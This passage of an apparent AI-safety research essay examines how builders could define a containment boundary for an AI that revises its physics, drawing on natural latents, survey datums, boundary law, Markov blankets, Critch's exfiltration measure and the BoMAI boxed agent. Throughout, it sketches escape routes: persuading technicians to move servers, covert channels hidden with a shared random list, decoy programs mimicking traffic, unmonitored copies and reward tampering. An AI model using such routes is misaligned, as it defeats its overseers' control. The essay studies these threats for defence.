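The conditions in *Natural Latents* are easy to apply to the server room, although the paper does not discuss containment. For one wall, $X_1$ could be a laser scan of the left half and $X_2$ a scan of the right half. Either scan reveals where the wall is, and once that position is known, the small errors in one scan don't help predict those in the other. The position is therefore close to a natural latent.

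Suppose the builders know only that the wall is somewhere within a 10-metre range, and want its position to the nearest centimetre. That leaves 1,000 possibilities, or about 10 bits of uncertainty. A scan with a typical error of 1 millimetre reduces this to an average of about 0.26 bits, nearly all from cases where the wall is close to the boundary between two centimetre intervals. A model that fully explains why the two scans agree can leave at most 0.52 of the 10 bits undetermined, whether it describes the wall as atoms, fields or something nobody has thought of yet.

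Now suppose the region ends at an imaginary line halfway across an open floor. Scanning the air at either end of the line doesn't help find it. The builders' latent isn't redundant, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the AI's model contains it. A strip of yellow tape would change that, because every piece of the tape shows where the line is. This is Norton's contrast between the walled city and the line on a map, and redundancy gives a way to measure the difference.

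The builders could also define the line as 5 metres from the wall. If the AI's model determines the wall's position, it also determines the line's position, provided the AI can still measure length. The AI can infer the standard of length from many objects, so that standard is also a good candidate for a natural latent. Surveyors also define empty places by their distance from solid objects.

The test suggests a way to help a model distinguish the two identical rooms, one above the other. Scans of the walls show the shape of the rooms but not which floor they are on. If the builders paint every wall on the ground floor red, each patch of wall also shows which floor it is on. A model that explains why all the patches in a room have the same colour would then lose that explanation if it merged the two rooms.

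The theorem doesn't settle what to do about the crawl space. It can show that the AI's new model still determines the heights of both the tiles and the concrete, but not which height the builders meant.

The theorem doesn't supply the function that recovers $\Lambda$ from $\Lambda^*$. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to do the hard work of matching words to latents. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that ignores the wall. An AI that replaces its floor plan with a network of cables may stop predicting laser scans, and its latents then don't have to explain why the two scans agree. The builders could address this by requiring the AI to keep predicting the scans, which would take some computation.

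### When the two models predict slightly different things

The assumption of agreement requires the models to agree only about the chosen observations, so a new theory of physics can satisfy it even though new theories usually make some new predictions. For example, Newton's theory and Einstein's give different predictions for Mercury's orbit but almost the same ones for a laser scan of a wall.

Two models that almost agree can still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post on the same research, gives the example of a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and the other is nearly certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about $2^{-50}$. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used, the two models are only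 about 50 bits apart. But the natural latent is the entire message in the first model and empty in the second, so the latents differ by a million bits.

The same could happen with a wall. Suppose the builders believe that its 1,000 panels are bolted to one frame, so that every panel reveals the wall's position, but the AI comes to believe that each panel slides on its own track. The AI's model then has 1,000 separate panel positions and no single position for the wall. Fifty bits is not much evidence, since 50 heads in a row provide that much in favour of a two-headed coin over a fair one.

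Some readers of the post were not sure this was a defect. One compared it to a short scientific paper with a decisive experiment, which can rightly change how a whole field thinks about the brain. The example of the panels supports this reply, because if they really slide separately, "the position of the wall" was a bad boundary and the builders ought to find out. Another reader doubted that a sensible agent would look for latents in the mixture at all. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate set of concepts for each and try to find out which is right.

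The post also offers a partial repair. An agent can construct a natural latent by resampling, which means redrawing each observation at random given the others, instead of choosing any natural latent. In the example, the agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but what each latent implies about the observations differs by only about 100 bits. A later addition proves a general bound, but it gets worse as the number of observations grows and is described there as mediocre.

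*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* suggests a check builders could make in advance. If a latent stays natural under any weighting of the models in a mixture, it is approximately natural in each model. Builders could take several theories the AI might adopt, vary their weights and see whether "the position of the wall" stays natural. The check covers only theories that somebody has thought to include, and de Blanc's suggestion of a family of possible ontologies has the same limit.

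### How surveyors deal with revised coordinates

Nobody has tried any of this with an AI that revised its physics, but surveyors have long kept regions fixed while their coordinates changed. Australia's 1994 datum, for example, moved with the continent, which drifts north-east by about 7 centimetres a year, so its coordinates gradually diverged from those of the global frame that satellites use. Geoscience Australia's *Geocentric Datum of Australia 2020 (GDA2020)* puts the difference at about 1.8 metres by 2020. The agency announced the correction as *Australia officially moves 1.8 metres northeast*, but only the coordinates changed.

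If a software update read the server room's 1994 coordinates in the new datum, the region would be 1.8 metres south-west of the room. An AI that obeyed the rule could then use equipment in the corridor but would have to avoid some of the equipment in the room.

The movement of the ground accounted for only part of the correction. Heights also fell by about 9 centimetres, according to Geoscience Australia, because the newer global frame describes the shape of the earth better. NSW Spatial Services, a state agency, lists legislative amendments among its documents on the new datum. The new datum is again fixed to the continent, but the ICSM, the committee that coordinates surveying in Australia, planned a second stage with a frame that continually models the continent's movement. People who want their house's coordinates to stay the same need a frame fixed to the continent, while a satellite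 receiver gives positions in something closer to the moving frame.

The United States is replacing its 1983 datum, whose origin is about 2 metres from the earth's centre of mass, with four frames that each turn with a different tectonic plate: the North American, Pacific, Caribbean and Mariana plates. A region defined only by "latitude and longitude" will therefore be in a slightly different place depending on which frame the reader assumes.

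In 1884 an international conference recommended a prime meridian through the centre of the transit instrument, a telescope at the Greenwich observatory. Satellite receivers now show zero longitude about 102 metres east of the line marked there. Malys, Seago and colleagues explain the gap in *Why the Greenwich meridian moved* (2015). Astronomers at the telescope found "up" from local gravity, which irregularities in the earth pull slightly to one side. Satellite systems instead take "up" to be perpendicular to a smooth model of the whole earth, as GPS World's *Prime meridian on the move* explains. The researchers also compared other old observatories and found that the shift at Greenwich was local, according to the University of Virginia's *Researchers Explain Why Greenwich Prime Meridian Moved* (2015).

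The Greenwich meridian suggests that objects are not always the best anchors. The 1884 conference wanted one meridian for both longitude and the world's time, and a line through the Greenwich telescope seemed to serve both purposes. When satellites revealed a difference between the two, the people who maintained the global frame kept the direction of the meridian plane, so that astronomical time continued without a jump, and let the line on the ground move away from the telescope. Royal Museums Greenwich (2015) points out that the original line was chosen rather than discovered, since a prime meridian is wherever one builds the telescope.

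### Monuments and coordinates in law

When the parts of a deed conflict, common-law courts generally give the most weight to natural monuments such as rivers and rocks, then to artificial ones such as posts and walls, and then to directions, distances and areas. If a deed places a boundary 100 metres away at the old oak, but the oak is 104 metres away, the land normally ends at the oak. The buyer and seller could see the tree but might have been wrong about the distance. The rule is only a guide to what the parties intended, and a court can set it aside if following it would produce an absurd result.

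Much of the western border between Canada and the United States was supposed to follow the 49th parallel. Surveyors marked it on the ground using instruments levelled by gravity, with the same kind of error as at Greenwich, and in places their monuments stand more than 100 metres from the parallel. The legal border now runs from monument to monument.

Legal boundaries are sometimes tied to coordinates instead. American states own the seabed out to a fixed distance from their coasts, and coastlines move as waves add or remove sand. The boundary between state and federal waters used to move with them, which caused problems for anyone with an oil lease nearby. Under federal law, once the Supreme Court has fixed such a boundary by coordinates, it stays "immobilized" at those coordinates.

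Judges and legislators can also change their minds when events make the original scheme unworkable. After earthquakes shifted the ground in Christchurch in 2010 and 2011, it was unclear whether property boundaries had moved with the fences and houses, and surveying could not settle the question. New Zealand passed a law in 2016 under which the boundaries had generally moved with the land, except where a landslip caused the movement.

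This experience is good evidence that objects can keep a region stable through repeated revisions of coordinates, but weak evidence that they can do so when the physics changes. Both Australian datums describe points on the ground, distances and directions, and surveyors can measure the same marks in both and publish a formula for converting between them. The surveyors never had to work with a theory that contained no points. They could also rely on courts and parliaments to settle hard cases, and the people who interpreted the old deeds had much the same concept of a wall as the people who wrote them.

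### Things the AI can move

The main drawback of using objects instead of coordinates is that the AI may be able to move the objects. Unlike a latitude, "this server" could be moved in a van, and "these walls" could be moved in a renovation.

Coordinates are less secure than that suggests. The AI can't move the place, but it may be able to change which place the numbers refer to, for example by installing a new datum or feeding false signals to a satellite receiver. Every practical coordinate system depends on physical marks, clocks and software, though the builders can make interference harder by choosing a system whose marks are numerous and far away.

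Surveyors use a compromise when somebody moves a boundary stone into the neighbour's field. The boundary stays where it was, and they use other evidence to find where the stone originally stood. The builders could likewise define the region as the space that the walls enclosed on the day of installation and record its position relative to many other objects, some of them in the street. If they used 21 such marks and took the median of the 21 estimates along each axis, an AI would have to shift at least 11 marks to push the result outside the range that the untouched marks give. Redundancy here protects the region from interference as well as from a change of ontology.

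A region that never follows its walls has a drawback too. If the company moves the whole installation to a new building for its own reasons, the AI is outside the region as soon as it arrives. The region could instead follow the walls unless the AI caused them to move. The law treats boundaries along rivers in a similar way. When a river shifts gradually, the boundary usually shifts with it, and the owner on one side gains land, but American courts generally don't let a landowner gain land by deliberately causing the shift.

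This comes close to the 2012 passage's requirement that no action of the AI may change the definition, but someone has to decide what counts as the AI causing a change. If the AI persuades a technician to take the server home, it clearly caused the move. If it truthfully reports that the room is too hot and the owners respond by renting a bigger one, the answer is less clear. An AI that wanted more space would have an incentive to send many truthful reports about the heat.

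### When is it still the same machine?

Walls tend to stay in one piece, but a server's parts are replaced all the time, so builders who define the region as "this server" must eventually decide what makes it the same server. Technicians may replace a disk this year, the power supply next year and the main circuit board after that. If the steel case with the serial number defines the server, an AI can stay in "this server" while technicians replace everything inside. If the original parts define it, the region shrinks with each repair. Someone could also assemble the discarded parts into a second machine, which could reasonably be called the original. Philosophers call this puzzle the ship of Theseus.

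Listing the serial number of every part would make the definition precise, but someone would have to keep the list up to date. If an AI runs on 10,000 machines and technicians replace 5% of them a year, the list changes about ten times a week, and each change could add a machine in the wrong building.

Large AI systems make the phrase "this server" even harder to use. One copy of a model may be split across many chips, while other copies run in other buildings. Data-centre operators also routinely move running programs from one machine to another, with an interruption too short for users to notice. The program has then left the machine the builders pointed at, although no hardware has moved.

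Defining the region as whatever hardware the AI runs on would permit the AI to go anywhere, because any hardware it moved to would become part of the region. The definition would, however, survive repairs, migrations and probably new physics.

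## Define the boundary by what crosses it

Builders care where an AI runs mainly because of what it could affect from there. A server that never leaves its rack can still do great damage through a forgotten network cable, and moving it to the wrong building is harmless if nothing it does affects anything around it. The builders could therefore define the boundary by what crosses it, rather than by place or hardware. The rule would be that no influence, or no information, may pass from the inside to the outside except through channels they have approved.

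The 2012 paper mentions this approach briefly, and Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, recommends it for AI boxing. His essay belongs to a series on the boundaries of living systems, from cell membranes to national borders. Critch argues that boundaries are easier to point at than preferences, because different observers can often agree on a boundary by counting bits of information but can only infer preferences from behaviour. He is replying to people who think an AI with the right values needs no box, because it will stay put if people prefer that.

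### Markov blankets

The basic tool is the Markov blanket, a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let $z$ stand for the variables inside a system, $s$ for those outside and $b$ for some set of variables in between. Then $b$ is a Markov blanket if

$$p(s, z \mid b) = p(s \mid b)\,p(z \mid b).$$

Anyone who knows $b$ learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. For example, if the server affects the world only through one cable, someone who has read all the traffic on that cable can't predict the rest of the building any better by opening the server. This is the mediation condition from *Natural Latents*, with the boundary as the latent.

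The Markov blanket has to cover a period of time. If the AI sent a file over a cable an hour ago, both sides now hold copies, even if the cable is idle. The two sides are independent given a full record of the cable's traffic, but not given its present state alone. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, first defined blankets by momentary states and now considers whole trajectories the proper way to define them.

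Similar boundaries exist in any world with local rules, whatever it is made of. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell one step ahead requires knowing only those eight cells outside it, while predicting it two steps ahead requires knowing the 24 cells around it. The boundary typically grows with the length of the prediction, and for a server room it can grow quickly because influences can travel at the speed of light. Without walls, predicting the room a thousandth of a second ahead could require knowing everything within 300 kilometres. Walls make the boundary much thinner by blocking or delaying most of those influences.

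### Measuring a leak

Real boundaries leak, so the builders need a measure of how much. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $X$ from learning $Y$ when $Z$ is already known. It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, so $b$ is a Markov blanket when $I(s;z \mid b) = 0$.

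In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch divides the state of the world at time $t$ into four parts. The interior is $V_t$, from "viscera", and the environment is $E_t$. Between them are an active boundary $A_t$, which the interior mostly controls, and a passive boundary $P_t$, which the environment mostly controls. For an Oracle AI, $A_t$ could be the text on its screen and $P_t$ the keys people press. Critch then defines exfiltration, the leak outwards, and infiltration, the leak inwards:

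$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \,\big|\, A_t, P_t, E_t\big),$$

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big).$$

Here "Agg" combines the values for all the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Exfiltration is what the interior reveals about the next state of the outside world to someone who already knows the screen, the keyboard and the present environment. It is the more important of the two for containment, although builders would also worry about an AI that could sense the outside through fluctuations in its power supply.

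Because the formula takes $A_t$ as known, the AI's answers on the screen don't count as a leak. This is sensible for an Oracle AI, but it means that an answer that persuades a technician to carry the server home also adds nothing to exfiltration. Critch discusses influence on people separately, under corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He says a corrigible AI must also respect a boundary around people's ability to decide whether to correct it. The builders would then have to define when persuasion violates the technician's boundary, which they can't do by counting bits on the AI's side.

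Critch gives no numbers, but an invented example with two bits makes the scale clearer. Let the bit inside be 0 or 1 at random at every step. The bit outside copies it 1% of the time and is otherwise random, so the two agree with a probability of $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$. If nothing else connects the inside to the outside, the leak in each step is

$$1 + 0.505 \log_2 0.505 + 0.495 \log_2 0.495 \approx 0.00007 \text{ bits}.$$

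At a billion steps a second, this amounts to about 72,000 bits a second, slightly more than a dial-up modem could carry. Even without clever coding, an AI could get the inside bit's value across with 99% reliability by holding it constant for about 54,000 steps, or 54 millionths of a second.

The choice of Agg can matter more than the size of the leak. Suppose another AI on a machine of the same speed sends nothing for a year except a gigabyte in a single second. Averaged over the year, its leak is about 0.00000025 bits a step, nearly 300 times smaller than that of the two random bits. The average hides a burst that the maximum would show immediately. An AI that models the world in shorter steps also gets a smaller figure for the same flow. The builders would do better to limit both the bits per second and the total number of bits, and to specify which clock measures the seconds.

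### Why relabelling makes no difference

This measure appeals to builders who expect the AI to revise its physics because it doesn't depend on what anyone calls the values of a variable. The formula for mutual information contains only probabilities. If $f$, $g$ and $h$ are one-to-one relabellings, then

$$I\big(f(X);\, g(Y) \,\big|\, h(Z)\big) = I(X;Y \mid Z).$$

The leak stays the same if the AI records temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, or measures position from a new datum. It also stays the same if the AI describes the server in terms of fields instead of atoms, provided each old state of the interior corresponds to exactly one new state of the interior, and likewise for the boundary and the environment. De Blanc needed a translation map because a goal defined on the old states assigns a value to each specific state, whereas Critch's formula does not refer to specific states.

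The relabelling must also keep each part separate, even if the new description of the whole world matches the old one state for state. Suppose the inside consists of two random bits that swap places at every step, and the outside is one random bit that never changes. Nothing crosses the boundary, so exfiltration is zero. Now let the AI describe the outside by whether its bit matches whichever inside bit is currently first. This loses no information, because the AI can recover the old outside bit from the new description and the inside bits. But the new outside variable changes whenever the two inside bits differ, so exfiltration calculated from it is one bit per step, although only the description has changed.

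Someone therefore still has to say which variables belong inside, outside and on the boundary before Critch's formula can be applied. Critch assumes that such a division exists, with nothing left out or counted twice, and says the parts need not be separate regions of space. He knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics but doesn't expect this to make the concept useless. That seems reasonable for cells and fences, but an AI that adopted a holographic description, with the server spread over a distant surface, would need a new division.

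### Finding a boundary in data

The AI might be able to find the division on its own. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests using causal discovery, which infers from data which variables influence which. Its author asked a specialist whether this could detect agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as roughly "possibly". Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, have since built a method that finds Markov blankets in recordings of simulated systems.

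Beck and Ramstead look for the blanket that allows the simplest description of the whole system. They need this criterion because blankets are everywhere. Even a single particle at a single moment has one, consisting of whatever directly affects it, whatever it directly affects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The number of candidates grows so quickly with the number of parts that nobody could search them all.

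Beck and Ramstead's program takes measurements of many small parts over time and labels each part at each moment as object, boundary or environment. A part's label can change, but it can't go from object to environment without being boundary in between. The program also keeps a few hidden variables that summarise the object, the boundary and the environment. The object's variables and the environment's can affect each other only through the boundary's. The program alternates between estimating the labels from the hidden variables and the hidden variables from the labels, and adjusts its rules of motion as it goes. It favours descriptions with few hidden variables. They ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best statistical score.

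They tested it on four simulations:

- Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks another out at the far end. With five balls, the program most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment, with a brief boundary at each collision. In the next most common result, the resting balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. An older method for fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball.
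- On a burning fuse, the program labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and it followed the flame along the fuse. Some runs labelled the burnt part as the object instead, but they scored worse.
- The Lorenz attractor is the path of a point that circles one of two centres and switches between them unpredictably. The program called the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" on the way between.
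- In a simulated cell that formed out of scattered particles, the program could use up to 11 objects and used five. It gave the membrane a new label once the membrane had grown rotating arms, and did the same for the nucleus when it tightened.

The program found these divisions without being told what to look for, and they mostly agree with what a person would see. Using it for containment would still be risky. Newton's cradle has two good divisions, and a rule to stay inside "the object" would mean something different in each. The cell's membrane became a different object when its shape changed, and a server room could do the same during a renovation. A method that can follow a flame along a fuse might also follow an AI from machine to machine, so that the AI was always inside its own boundary. Any containment rule needs reliable predictions, and Beck and Ramstead say their present version,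 which relies on linear approximations, doesn't provide them.

They also count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike, whatever is inside. If an AI moved out of the server and left behind a simple program that reproduced its usual traffic, an observer who checked only the type of object in the rack would notice no change.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extends the method to product design by adding requirements. This version penalises a division that fails to do what the designer wants, even if it fits the data well. When the data are too weak to determine what kind of boundary an object has, the requirements largely determine it. Possati presents this as a proof of concept, tested in simulation. Builders could use the same approach to state what the server room is for, which de Blanc's method could not take into account. But they would have to state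 that purpose in terms the program could evaluate, such as the average temperature of the boundary.

### Blankets in the model and in the world

In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of a model, which is a network of variables that somebody drew to represent a system. Bruineberg and colleagues object that supporters of the free energy principle, a theory of living things associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treat blankets in such models as real boundaries in the world. According to Beck and Ramstead, these critics also argue that finding a blanket depends on substantial modelling choices. This is a serious problem for containment because changing the model could move the boundary even if nobody touched the server.

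Beck and Ramstead answer that a label needs no metaphysical significance as long as it helps people predict. Physicists call a bundle of smaller particles a "proton" because the label helps them predict how the bundle will behave. Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, accepts that the blankets of living agents don't mark a unique or fixed boundary. This works well for scientists, who can draw different boundaries for different purposes. But a containment rule has to use one boundary, and the most predictive one may not keep people safe.

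*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) criticises the idea on biological grounds. Living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so an organism can't have a stable blanket. The commentary contrasts organisms with machines, and a server bolted into a rack has a fairly stable boundary, but software that a data centre moves between machines is more like an organism.

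Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection about movement and credits it to Sam Eisenstat. A model's variables might describe small regions of space at particular times. If a grasshopper will jump left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of those variables can enclose just the grasshopper, because the regions it will occupy depend on which way it jumps. A set that covers both landing places also encloses a lot of empty grass. The same is true of a program that a data centre will send to whichever of two buildings is less busy.

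One reply is that a blanket can be a quantity such as "the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is", rather than a fixed list of regions. This quantity has a value whichever way the grasshopper jumps. Demski no longer endorses the original argument. But defining variables this way requires a model that can already identify the grasshopper, and it may lose the simple causal picture that shows which variables are inputs and which are outputs. Before he changed his mind, Demski said in a conversation reported in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* that he knew of no existing framework for doing this, though he saw no fundamental obstacle to one. Three other researchers told the author that they disagreed with Demski's criticism.

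### Channels nobody knew about

In 1850, a builder could have made a brick room that seemed sealed, with every gap plugged, every window covered and every wall padded against sound. A spark inside would still have sent radio waves through the brick, decades before Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves in the late 1880s. The builder could have correctly calculated zero exfiltration from a model of physics without radio, even though the waves were leaving the room.

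The rule "No information gets out" meant the same before and after Hertz's discovery, which showed people that the room didn't satisfy it. This is an advantage over coordinates. An AI that sincerely tried to obey the rule could apply it to a new kind of wave as soon as it discovered one, and check whether its own circuits gave off any. Modern computers give off radio waves, and in 1985 Wim van Eck showed that somebody outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a screen from its stray emissions.

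To apply the rule to a new channel, someone has to assign the new variables to one of the four parts. If the AI classifies the new wave as part of the environment, anything it sends through the wave counts as exfiltration. If it classifies the wave as part of the active boundary, along with the screen, the same message no longer counts. The AI could argue for the second choice because the interior does control the wave. The builders should therefore list the approved channels and specify that every variable discovered later belongs to the environment unless they decide otherwise.

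The builders also can't check the rule for a channel they don't know about. If the AI discovers it first, the builders' calculation will still give zero. Any proposal that depends on a sealed room has the same problem, including the one for BoMAI, an agent designed to work behind a closed door with its human operator.

Even a known channel can be hard to monitor. Suppose the AI and an accomplice both know a published list of random 0s and 1s. At each step, the AI sends 1 along a wire if its secret bit differs from the next digit on the list, and 0 if they match. Someone who compares the secret bits with the wire will find no correlation, but the accomplice can read every bit. Critch's formula correctly gives one bit per step because it treats the environment as known, and the environment includes the digits. But observers trying to find a boundary by counting bits have to know which digits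 to include in the calculation.

A limit of exactly zero on what crosses the boundary is unattainable, because every computer gives off heat and nothing can block its gravity. The builders would have to allow some leakage, and decide how much before they knew what other leakage a future theory would reveal.

### Stray electrons and deliberate ones

The 2012 paper contrasts a stray electron that escapes from the box with a deliberate stream of electrons. The builders want to permit the first and forbid the second, but the amount of information can be the same for both. In the example with the 0.00007-bit leak, the outside bit might be an electrical disturbance on a neighbouring wire, and the inside bit an intermediate result in harmless arithmetic. Or the AI might have noticed the disturbance and started feeding an encrypted message into that part of the circuit. Well-encrypted messages look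 like random bits, so the probabilities in each step, and therefore the leak, are the same in both cases.

A limit on the number of bits that cross the boundary might block a harmless leak and allow a dangerous one. The sound of a server's fan may reveal how hard the server is working from second to second, which adds up to thousands of bits a day that nobody minds. A prearranged signal telling an accomplice to start an attack needs only one bit.

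Some deliberate effects carry no information. If an AI builds a laser and keeps it on at constant brightness, and everyone knows in advance that it will, then nobody can learn anything new about the beam from the state of the interior. The mutual information between the interior and the beam is zero, even while the laser burns through the wall. Mutual information depends on the probabilities that someone assigns to possible histories of the world, and an event they are sure will happen adds nothing to it, however destructive the event is.

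The builders could fix this by changing the interior on purpose and measuring the effect outside. The channel's capacity is the highest rate at which they could send information through it by choosing those changes well. For the two random bits, the capacity is the same 0.00007 bits a step, but for the laser it is large, since the AI could switch the beam on and off. Capacity measures what the AI could do through a channel, not what it is doing. It therefore also counts the heat from the server, because the AI could send a message by working harder at some moments than at others.

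The difference between the stray electron and the stream is why the AI acts. The disturbance in the neighbouring wire is an accident if the AI would run the same arithmetic without the wire there, but a signal if the AI chose the arithmetic because of the disturbance. The traffic across the boundary can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require examining how the AI plans.

In Critch's related idea, scoped consequentialism, an agent has both a goal and a scope, which is the set of things in the world it may consider and use in pursuing the goal. His example is an electrician who may repair the thermostat in a house but may not use it to send emails from the owner's account, even to ask for wire cutters. Similarly, an AI in a server room would be allowed to give off stray heat as a by-product but not to use it as a tool. This matches what the builders want better than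 a limit in bits, but it brings back the problem of ontology because they have to describe the scope in the AI's terms.

### Identify the AI by a signal

The builders must also define what has to stay inside the boundary, and "the AI" is as hard to define as the room. The 2012 paper suggests identifying the AI as whatever software receives a signal that people control and can locate. For example, the builders might send random digits down a cable to the server and require that whatever receives them never be outside the room. They would not need a theory of what the AI is made of. The digits would still arrive if the AI replaced atoms with fields in its model of physics, or if technicians replaced every part of the server.

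The builders could also test whether a program had received the signal. The chance of its memory matching 100 random binary digits by luck is about one in $10^{30}$, so a match is strong evidence that the digits reached it. This holds even if the memory's states have been relabelled, provided the builders know how to reverse the relabelling.

The definition is too broad, though. It includes a program that logs the cable's traffic and a backup disk that a technician takes home, because both receive the digits. It is also too narrow, because the AI could start a copy in another building without passing the digits on. The definition wouldn't count that copy as the AI, although the builders wanted to prevent such copies.

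People could make the signal necessary for the AI to run, as well as recognisable. If the AI's program were encrypted and the signal's digits contained a key that changed every second, a copy could run only if the signal reached it. People might then be able to trace the copy by following the signal, or stop it by cutting the signal off. But the AI could forward the key through a channel nobody knew about, and if it could write software, it could write a successor that needed no key.

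## Enforce the boundary from outside and leave it undefined for the AI

An AI that tries to obey a rule about a room has to know what the room is. If the AI has nothing to gain outside the room, it doesn't need the rule or any concept of the room that a change in its model of physics could spoil. On this view, the builders should stop trying to specify the region and instead build good walls and design the AI's reward so that nothing beyond the walls can increase it.

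AIXI's reward signal still works if the agent's model of physics changes, but de Blanc objected that the agent may try to manipulate the signal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). This agent also seeks as much reward as possible, but its design is meant to prevent it from getting any by acting on the outside world.

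### A reward that stops at the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, $m$. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but before the door opens, the computer records a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator is back in the room, and the door then locks again.

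At step $j$ of an episode, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

$$r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_{m-1},$$

the reward for the rest of that episode. Later episodes count for nothing, which is why the name includes "myopic".

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest answers earn a reward of 0.7 per step, or 70 in total. BoMAI also finds a plan to persuade the operator to leave after 20 steps and do something outside that sets the reward to 1 at every step of every later episode. The plan earns only 14 in the current episode because the other 80 steps give no reward, so BoMAI rejects it. An ordinary agent that adds up its reward over 100 episodes would expect 7,000 from honest answers and 9,914 from the plan.

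Many AI safety researchers expect a capable agent to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception because it can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize.

BoMAI's objective doesn't mention walls, atoms or coordinates. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) add in an extended version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, that the agent's model need not contain anything people would recognise as a state of the world. BoMAI could replace the floor plan in its model with a network of cables, or the atoms with fields, and would still be adding up the same rewards.

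BoMAI learns partly from a mentor, a second person who chooses the actions in some episodes. It is more likely to hand an episode to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the world models BoMAI considers include the true one, and that the policies it considers include the mentor's.

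### What BoMAI has to believe

The sealed room removes the motive to act outside only if BoMAI believes that acting outside is useless. Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI could believe its reward is the number the operator types, but it might instead believe its reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI believes the second, it has a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell.

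Data can't separate the two, so the agent's initial probabilities have to favour the right one. Cohen and colleagues favour models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that uses tapes as memory. Between episodes the machine has unlimited tape, enough to bring the whole outside world up to date. During an episode, while it is producing observations and rewards, it can use only $\ell$ cells of tape. The initial probability of a model is proportional to

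$$\beta^{\ell},$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the builders choose. With $\beta = 1/2$, a model that needs 40 extra cells starts out about a trillion times less probable. The 2021 version also penalises the number of internal states a machine has, because doubling that number is as good as adding a cell.

To prove anything about this, Cohen and colleagues have to define which models are harmless. They call a model benign if the reward it predicts always matches some feature of the real world that the current episode's actions can't influence through the outside world. The number the operator types is such a feature, but the memory cell isn't if somebody could alter it after the door opens.

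The main safety theorem depends on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption. According to this assumption, any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more space during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the world does. The idea is that every accurate model has to simulate the room, and a model that also simulates the outside during the episode needs extra memory for it. Let $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ be the model BoMAI considers most probable at the start of episode $i$. The theorem is then

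$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign for all } i > i_0\big] = 1.$$

The proof has three steps. First, BoMAI's favourite model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate about the consequences of what BoMAI actually does. Second, if $\beta$ is small enough, the favourite eventually stops using more space than the true model. A small $\beta$ can make the true model start out, say, 1,000 times as probable as all the larger models combined, and the chance that larger models keep overtaking it forever is then at most 1 in 1,000. Third, by the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more space than the true one must be benign.

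A small $\beta$ slows learning because it also penalises the true model. Cohen and colleagues' limit on how often BoMAI consults the mentor is inversely proportional to the true model's initial probability. If the true model needs a billion cells and $\beta$ is $1/2$, the penalty alone divides that probability by about $10^{300{,}000{,}000}$, so the limit is finite but of no practical use.

The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for testing agents. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median and compared the width of its largest layer with the number of variables in the task. The width tends to grow with the number of variables, from 8 units for a pendulum with 3 variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. But the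 network for an easier version of the walking task, which also has 24 variables, is only 400 units wide. Most such networks choose actions rather than predict the world, and their designers had no particular reason to save memory.

Cohen and colleagues don't claim these data are conclusive. They say a better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they hadn't found data for that. The 2021 version relies on the same ten tasks.

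### Where the boundary comes back

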